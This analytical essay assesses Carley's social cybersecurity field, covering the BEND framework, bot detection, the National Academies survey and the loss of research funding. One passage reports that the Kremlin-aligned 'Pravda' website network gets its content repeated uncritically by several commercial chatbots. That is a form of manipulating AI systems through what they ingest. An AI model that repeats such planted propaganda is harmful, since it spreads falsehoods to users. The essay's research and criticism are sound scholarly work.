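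Some steps of the story are also better supported than others. Carley refers readers to Benigni and colleagues for the details, but their article doesn't name the Firibi bots or mention the charity site. It does describe small groups of accounts in which every member repeatedly mentioned all the others along with one or more "parent" accounts. The team believed these groups were bots, hypothesised that they were meant to make the parent accounts look more popular, and removed the bots from the rest of the analysis.

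In his thesis, Benigni also plotted the bots' daily mentions against the number of times their followers mentioned the accounts the bots were promoting. The two series moved together, and he took this to imply that the bots had generated discussion of those accounts. They may have, but news from Syria could also have made both the bots and their followers busier on the same days, and the correlation can't rule that out.

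The claim about visibility is also an inference. The National Academies committee writes that Twitter's algorithms "seem to" favour super-spreaders and that messages from echo chambers "appear to be" prioritised, because researchers were judging the algorithm from outside. Carley omits these qualifications, reporting that the charity message "was then prioritized."

The committee makes the strongest claim about donations. It states that members of the community "were swayed by this bot to give money", but it gives no amount and no number of donors. Benigni and colleagues have no data on donations, and the mentions in Benigni's plot can't show whether anyone paid. Carley claims only that the bots redirected attention to the site. The case is good evidence that somebody built a network of bots to promote particular accounts, and fair evidence that other users talked about those accounts more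 as a result, but the claim about donations needs a separate source.

### What Carley expected from AI

Carley wanted AI in a supporting role, with people who understand society in charge. Her main worry was training data. A bot detector learns from examples labelled by hand, and by the time the labelling is finished, the bots have changed. Detectors trained on different examples often disagree about the same account, and they give a probability without a reason, so the analyst still has to decide. She also thought AI would help least with unusual stories that spread quickly. AI could check the facts in a conspiracy theory, but that would not solve the problem when an anti-vaccine campaign relied on innuendo.

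Sentiment analysis classifies a message as positive or negative. According to Carley, the sentiment of a whole message is the opposite of its sentiment towards the word of interest "as much as 50%" of the time. Her example is a message from someone who hates Russian interference and hates seeing the United States treated as evil. The message is negative overall but positive towards the United States. NetMapper, the text-analysis program she uses with BEND, measures sentiment towards the chosen word, along with cues to the writer's emotional state. Carley doesn't say which messages produced the 50% figure, and "as much as" makes it a maximum, so it's best read as a warning. She also gives no error rate for NetMapper.

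Carley's advice to leave the final judgement to an analyst has lasted better than her account of why the tools fail. Current language models can follow a written instruction to find the attitude towards a particular country without first needing thousands of hand-labelled messages, and they easily handle sentences like Carley's example. But researchers still need some hand-coded messages to measure how often the model is wrong. In the Clemson study of Storm-1516, the language model missed 42% of the posts about corruption that human coders had found.

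AI has also changed the accounts themselves. A language model can now hold the delicate conversations that once needed a person, so it is harder to tell a bot from a cyborg or a troll by its writing. In *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, Ng and Carley (2025) call bots "AI agents" and divide them into fifteen personas, each specialised in a type of behaviour or content. They stress that people use bots to spread both good and bad information. If so, identifying an account as a bot is weaker evidence of manipulation than the early work tended to suggest.

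Campaigners can now also target chatbots. The "Pravda" network is a large set of websites that promote the Kremlin's views, and researchers have found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini repeated its content uncritically. Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs*, cite this as a reason to study websites as well as social media. A chatbot that repeats a false story from such a site can spread it to people who belong to no topic-oriented community, and the 2020 procedure has no step for finding those people.

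### Whether outsiders can check the results

In 2019 the National Academies committee also doubted whether software could classify maneuvers automatically. A year later Carley reported that ORA-PRO included measures for all sixteen maneuvers, that these had been tested on Twitter data, and that analysts had used them in NATO and naval exercises, elections and disasters. This shows that people can run the software in realistic conditions. But she doesn't report how often its scores agree with those of human coders, which was the committee's concern.

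Other researchers can't easily check the original BEND metrics for themselves. Carragher and colleagues call the metrics proprietary and say they therefore couldn't compare the formulas with their own, even though Carley is a co-author of their paper. Her company sells ORA-PRO, and she wrote in 2020 that no other off-the-shelf tool could match the depth of its data. Charging for software doesn't make a method wrong, but a science needs its measures to be open to inspection.

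In the 2025 paper, Carragher and colleagues ran the original metrics on the websites of twenty think tanks, some European, some American and some Kremlin-aligned "pseudo think tanks". Every site scored zero for Back, although more than half of them linked to others in their own group. globalresearch.ca and southfront.press scored highest for Bridge, but neither linked to any think tank outside its group. Carley designed the metrics for social media and they may work much better there, but outsiders can't check this without the formulas.

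The team's replacement formulas are public, which is a clear improvement, and it means that readers can find their weaknesses. If a site has $L_{in}$ links to think tanks in its own group and $L_{out}$ links to the others, then:

$$\text{Back}=\frac{L_{in}}{1+L_{in}+L_{out}}\qquad \text{Bridge}=\frac{L_{out}}{1+L_{in}+L_{out}}$$

For any site with more than a few links, the Back and Bridge scores add up to almost exactly one, so a high Back score means a low Bridge score. The two scores are therefore effectively a single measurement of what BEND presents as two maneuvers.

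Another new measure, Negate, is meant to detect attacks on a website's standing. A site's score rises when low-quality sites link to it, because saboteurs sometimes buy bad links to damage a competitor's search ranking. The pseudo think tanks scored highest, at 0.66, against 0.61 for the American sites and 0.57 for the European ones. But earlier research had found websites that seemed to exist only to link to the pseudo think tanks, so many of the poor links probably came from their own promoters. A high score can therefore result from either sabotage or clumsy promotion. Carragher and colleagues claim only "face validity" for their metrics, meaning that the results look sensible, and the Negate results don't quite meet that standard.

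The 2025 list also replaces "Nuke" with "Negate", which has the meaning that "Neutralize" had in 2020. "Neutralize" now means making a group irrelevant. Anyone comparing BEND results across years has to check which definitions the researchers used.

Access to data is a separate obstacle. In 2014 Benigni and colleagues could download hundreds of millions of tweets through Twitter's public interface. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, and even well-equipped researchers such as the Clemson team now have less data. Repeating the older studies is harder still, because Twitter has suspended many of the accounts they examined. Researchers have since applied BEND to Facebook pages and Telegram groups, which makes the research less dependent on one platform but doesn't make the earlier results easier to check.

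Carragher and colleagues name DISARM as another established framework alongside BEND. They say that network scientists often favour BEND because it quantifies changes to both narratives and communities, and their examples of its use include studies of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout, Chinese state media and Russian-aligned bots around the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. DISARM is an open catalogue of the techniques that disinformation operators use, modelled on the catalogues cybersecurity teams use to describe break-ins. It is more popular with governments, and the European Union's diplomatic service uses it in its reports on foreign information manipulation. DISARM doesn't measure how a community changes, so it can't replace what BEND attempts. But an investigator in one country can use it to label a campaign, and a colleague in another can look up exactly what the label means without needing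 particular software.

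## The National Academies agenda and the claim to be a field

Independent tests of BEND would have to come from researchers outside Carley's circle who see themselves as working on the same problem. Carley says thousands of people work in social cybersecurity. The most authoritative support for calling them a field comes from the Decadal Survey, which the National Academies published in March 2019.

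A decadal survey sets out research priorities for the next ten years. The Academies developed the format for agencies such as NASA and the US Geological Survey. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sponsored this survey, the first to cover the social and behavioral sciences. Its preface describes the process as an experiment. Paul Sackett, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, chaired the committee of sixteen, which included Carley, scholars from other disciplines and people with long experience of intelligence work. Eleven outside experts reviewed a draft, though the Academies did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. According to Templin (2019), in *New decadal survey for the social and behavioral sciences presents guidance*, the committee mainly advised the intelligence agencies to make sustained collaboration with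 social and behavioral scientists a key priority.

### What chapter 6 offers intelligence analysts

The committee devoted chapter 6 to social cybersecurity and saw two main benefits for the agencies. The agencies could assess, predict and limit online attacks on American citizens, companies and institutions, and they could monitor and forecast changes in how people behave in other countries. The second benefit is foreign intelligence rather than defence, so methods meant to protect an open society would also help the agencies watch other societies.

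Analysts rely heavily on public information, and the National Academies committee wanted them to recognise when an adversary has tampered with it. They also need to know which groups, including their own colleagues, are at risk of manipulation. The committee suggested that the agencies borrow from research on hospitals and nuclear power plants, where a "safety culture" keeps staff alert to risks in their daily work.

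The chapter ends with two formal conclusions. Conclusion 6-1 is that a multidisciplinary research strategy, based on computational social science, would give the agencies "significant support" against social cyberattacks in the coming decade. It could help them to detect bots and track the impact of an attack, for example. Conclusion 6-2 lists the research that the agencies could pay for:

- general methods for assessing bias in online data and for drawing conclusions when some of the data is missing or wrong
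- methods that follow changes in social networks and in narratives at the same time
- theories of influence that analysts can use in practice, and that cover the network, the people and bots in it, their emotions and biases, and the features of the technology that an attacker can exploit.

The first item is a sensible priority, because an analyst who doesn't know which posts a platform has removed can't tell how large a campaign was. But both conclusions are about what research might achieve, not whether existing methods work. The committee was also made up largely of researchers, so its call for more research is unsurprising.

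### The path of the definition

Carley and her co-authors published their definition of social cybersecurity in 2018. The National Academies committee kept the half about understanding and forecasting nearly unchanged, reworded the half about preserving a society's essential character, and cited the 2018 paper in its account of the field. In 2020 Carley quoted the reworded version and introduced it with "As noted by the National Academies of Science". She credited the Academies again in an essay for the Knight Foundation, a private funder of journalism and research. Her 2020 article doesn't cite the 2018 paper, so a reader could easily think the Academies had defined the field and Carley was following them.

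The chapter cites the 2018 paper openly, the committee's membership is public, and the Academies appoint people who know the subject. The Academies also hold the whole committee responsible for the text, so the chapter should not be treated as Carley's own. The other fifteen members accepted the definition, and their acceptance carries some weight because most of them worked on other subjects, but they did not discover the field independently of Carley.

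The same is true of some of the chapter's evidence. The claim that the number of papers had grown exponentially over ten years comes from the 2018 paper. The committee relied on papers Carley and her colleagues had collected when it observed that hundreds of studies had analysed text but only a few had analysed images or video. It also cited a social cybersecurity working group and a conference as signs that researchers were "quickly coalescing as a formal discipline". Carley had chaired that conference in 2018, and according to the South Big Data Hub (2020), she and Agarwal chaired the working group. About 150 people attended the group's day of panels on disinformation at the 2019 conference, which is a good turnout for a specialist meeting but little evidence of how researchers elsewhere saw themselves.

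### Seven research areas

The committee identified seven research opportunities, and Carley listed seven core research areas the following year.

| National Academies chapter, 2019 | Carley, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Social cyberforensics: who is conducting an attack | Social cyber-forensics: who is conducting an attack, and often what type of actor |
| Information maneuvers: the strategies attackers use | Information maneuvers: the strategies and their intent, with early warning |
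| Intent identification: the perpetrator's motive | Motive identification: the perpetrator's motive, quickly and at scale |
| Cross-media movement: tracing attackers and impact across platforms | Diffusion: tracing and predicting a campaign's spread |
| Real-time measurement: how effective an attack is | Effectiveness: short-term and long-term impact |
| At-risk groups: who is most susceptible | Governance: what laws and policies are needed |
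| Mitigation: the most effective responses | Mitigation: countering attacks and making communities resilient |

Six of the seven rows match closely. The exception is at-risk groups, which have no separate entry in Carley's list, though her interest in resilient communities covers part of the subject. The committee's discussion of these groups included the awkward finding, from research on the 2016 election, that older people, better-educated people and people who consumed more media were better at recognising false stories. The committee also warned that there was little evidence for the media education usually offered as protection.

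Governance probably appears only in the later list because the two texts had different readers. The committee was advising agencies that have to work within existing rules, and it noted that those rules might prevent them from using even a perfect countermessage. Carley was also writing for people who could change the rules.

Identifying attackers remains difficult. In 2019 the committee hoped that unconscious habits of style might serve as "writeprints", although most of this work was at an early stage and limited to English. In her 2020 Knight essay, *Social influence campaign in the cyber information environment*, Carley wrote that somebody was orchestrating the online debate about the US election but that nobody knew who. Style has since become a weaker clue, because generative AI can word the same message in many ways.

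In *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, Scala (2026) recommends that defenders act before they know who is responsible. Analysts would group accounts, messages, websites and timings that seem related into an "information manipulation set", a concept Scala takes from Viginum and the European Union's diplomatic service. They would then rate separately how confident they are that the set is manipulation and how much harm it could do. A weak suspicion of something very harmful might justify urgent monitoring, while a well-established but harmless operation might need only a written record. This is a practical way to choose a response, but it does not solve the problem of attribution. Scala proposes tabletop exercises to test whether the approach leads to better decisions.

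Platforms hold evidence that outsiders lack, such as login patterns and device information. In late August 2026, X announced it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that a platform's signals may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it. DiResta used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 studies of them between 2019 and 2024.

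There has been more progress on measuring effectiveness, on which the committee found little research in 2019. DiResta's former team and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later examined six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 84% received no likes. Likes are a crude measure, and Carley wanted researchers to go beyond them to effects such as polarisation. Still, a campaign that almost nobody reacts to is unlikely to have polarised many people. The Clemson study of Storm-1516 went further by measuring changes in what people discussed, but it did so long after the event, and the committee had hoped for measurement in real time.

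### Has a science emerged?

In 2020, Carley's evidence that social cybersecurity was a new science was mainly bibliographic. She and her colleagues had identified 1,437 papers published up to 2019, which drew on 43 disciplines. They had also mapped who wrote papers with whom, and found that the core of this network had grown between 2018 and late 2019.

The papers show that many people were studying online manipulation, but it is less clear that they were all contributing to one science. Carley and her colleagues decided which papers counted, and she doesn't give their search terms in the 2020 article. They set privacy aside as a separate field. If they had done the same with disinformation, the largest topic in the collection, social cybersecurity would have looked much smaller. The earlier claim of exponential growth has a similar weakness. Research on social media of every kind expanded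 quickly in the 2010s, and the committee didn't check whether this part of it grew faster than the rest.

The 43 disciplines are also weaker evidence of collaboration than they appear. Carley's team assigned disciplines to journals based on each journal's main fields. A paper by three computer scientists in a journal of computing and sociology would therefore seem to count for both disciplines, even if no sociologist had worked on it.

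Carley's own article contains the strongest evidence against calling social cybersecurity a field. Near the start she writes that scientists from many disciplines are "working collaboratively", but in the conclusion she says that most researchers in the area didn't know of others outside their own group, and professors often didn't know of others at their own university. The work appeared in hundreds of venues, none of them dominant, and was a fringe interest in every existing discipline. Researchers who don't know of one another can't build on one another's results, and doing so is much of what distinguishes a science from a collection of papers on similar subjects.

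Carley could reasonably reply that she called the science "emerging", and that new fields often start with scattered people who need a name to find one another. The growing core of co-authors is some evidence that this was starting to happen. On this reading, though, the article is partly an attempt to create the discipline it describes. That is a respectable aim, and her call for more coordination follows from it, but the 1,437 papers can't show that the attempt succeeded.

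### Who uses the name

A better test is whether researchers with no connection to Carley have adopted the term. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (Mulahuwaish, Qolomany and colleagues, 2025), which reviews methods for detecting attacks, is the most substantial recent work to use it, but is only partly independent because Carley is one of its eight authors. The other seven work at six other institutions, two of them in Qatar, so the term has at least spread beyond Carnegie Mellon.

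The meaning of "social cybersecurity" has also broadened, with Mulahuwaish and colleagues including cyberbullying, spam and cybercrime. They start from the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that people are often the weakest link in security, which is mainly a point about protecting computers. They also write that social cybersecurity shares with cybersecurity the goal of protecting "data and systems", which blurs Carley's distinction between the two. They found papers by searching for "social cybersecurity" and close variants, and acknowledged that their choice of databases might have biased the selection. The search terms are a larger problem, because they can miss people who do the same work under another name.

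Many people use other names for this work. DiResta writes of "foreign influence research", and Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media calls its work social media research. The encyclopedia article *Disinformation research* covers many of the same topics and notes that each review of that literature divides the field differently. The committee also listed "computational propaganda" and "social media analytics" among the other names for the work.

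Some independent researchers use Carley's vocabulary or something close to it, but "social cybersecurity" hasn't become the standard name for the subject. Arceneaux and Harman adopted the name for their policy proposal. Scala writes about "social cyber attacks", a phrase Goolsby had used in 2012, but takes the main concepts from European work on foreign information manipulation.

Few scholars seem to have argued against it either. Mueller and Grindal come closest to a direct objection when they complain about grouping influence with cybersecurity, but they are criticizing US policy more than Carley's science. The lack of criticism may mean that other scholars accept the label, or equally that they have never needed to take a position on it.

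### Follow-up and funding

The intelligence agencies do not appear to have announced any research programme based on chapter 6. COSSA's *National Academies Hosts Official Launch of Decadal Survey* (2019) describes an event on 30 September 2019 at which committee members, federal representatives and research organisations discussed the findings and next steps. There is no public evidence that the chapter changed what the agencies did, though they don't publicise everything they fund and may have used it without saying so.

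Carley attributed the growth in collaboration largely to two other funders, the Knight Foundation and the Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative. The Pentagon started Minerva in 2008 to pay for social science relevant to national security, and had already tried to end the programme by the time Carley's article appeared. WGBH's *As the war on terror winds down the Pentagon cuts social science* (2020) reports that critics thought Minerva had never quite met expectations, while others valued it as one of the few Pentagon programmes that brought in outside researchers to study big questions. Minerva was still making new awards in 2024.

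In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping 91 social science studies, which it said would save $30 million in a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs* quotes a report in *Science* that the cuts included all of Minerva, whose website then went offline. Evans (2025), whose own team lost three Defense Department projects, also described the programme as "shuttered in its entirety".

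A list of terminated awards from the Department of Defense (2025) includes a Carnegie Mellon project on models of "Covert Online Information Campaigns" and an Arizona State project on forensics for covert influence. The list gives universities but not investigators, so it doesn't show whether Carley or Liu ran them. On a companion list from the department, Washington State University had $4.0 million to study disinformation, influence operations and social cohesion in African crisis regions. Oxford had $2.1 million to compare how cognitive biases and cultural values affect Russian and Chinese information operations. Princeton and Cardiff had $2.6 million to study information threats and their effects, which researchers had found hard to measure. These amounts are the full values of the awards, not the sums still unspent. Several of the projects directly addressed the committee's priorities.

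Other federal agencies made similar cuts. Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates*, reported in April that the foundation was ending grants for research on misinformation. Indicator noted that the foundation cited only a presidential action of 20 January as justification. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported that the National Institutes of Health had cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how these undermine treatment for cancer and HIV.

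The cuts came after a political campaign that portrayed research on online manipulation as censorship. DiResta helped to run one of the accused projects, the Election Integrity Partnership, and disputes this account. According to DiResta, a State Department centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips during the 2020 election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and none of the 15 included a request to remove posts. DiResta has an interest in the dispute but has published links to the full documents. The government ended the grants for reasons of policy, so their loss is not evidence about the quality of the science. The loss does matter for the claim that social cybersecurity is a field, because Carley had credited one of these programmes with bringing its researchers together.

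Some private support remains. The *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of OSoMe, the Indiana observatory, thanks the Knight Foundation for its funding. It also describes a difficult funding environment, growing barriers to data and the targeting of researchers for their work. The observatory still receives federal money for some subjects. One of its professors is helping to lead a project on antisemitism with a $6 million award from the National Endowment for the Humanities.

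Carley's centre also kept training people after the Minerva cuts. Carnegie Mellon University's *IDeaS in the News* (2025) describes a two-week event in Orlando in March 2025 for participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used BEND to look for disinformation and maneuvers in social media data, which was entirely synthetic for the first time. Synthetic data protects real people's privacy, and trainers know the right answers in advance. But a trainee who finds the maneuvers that Carnegie Mellon put into an exercise may still miss those in a real campaign, because its organisers did not design it around BEND.
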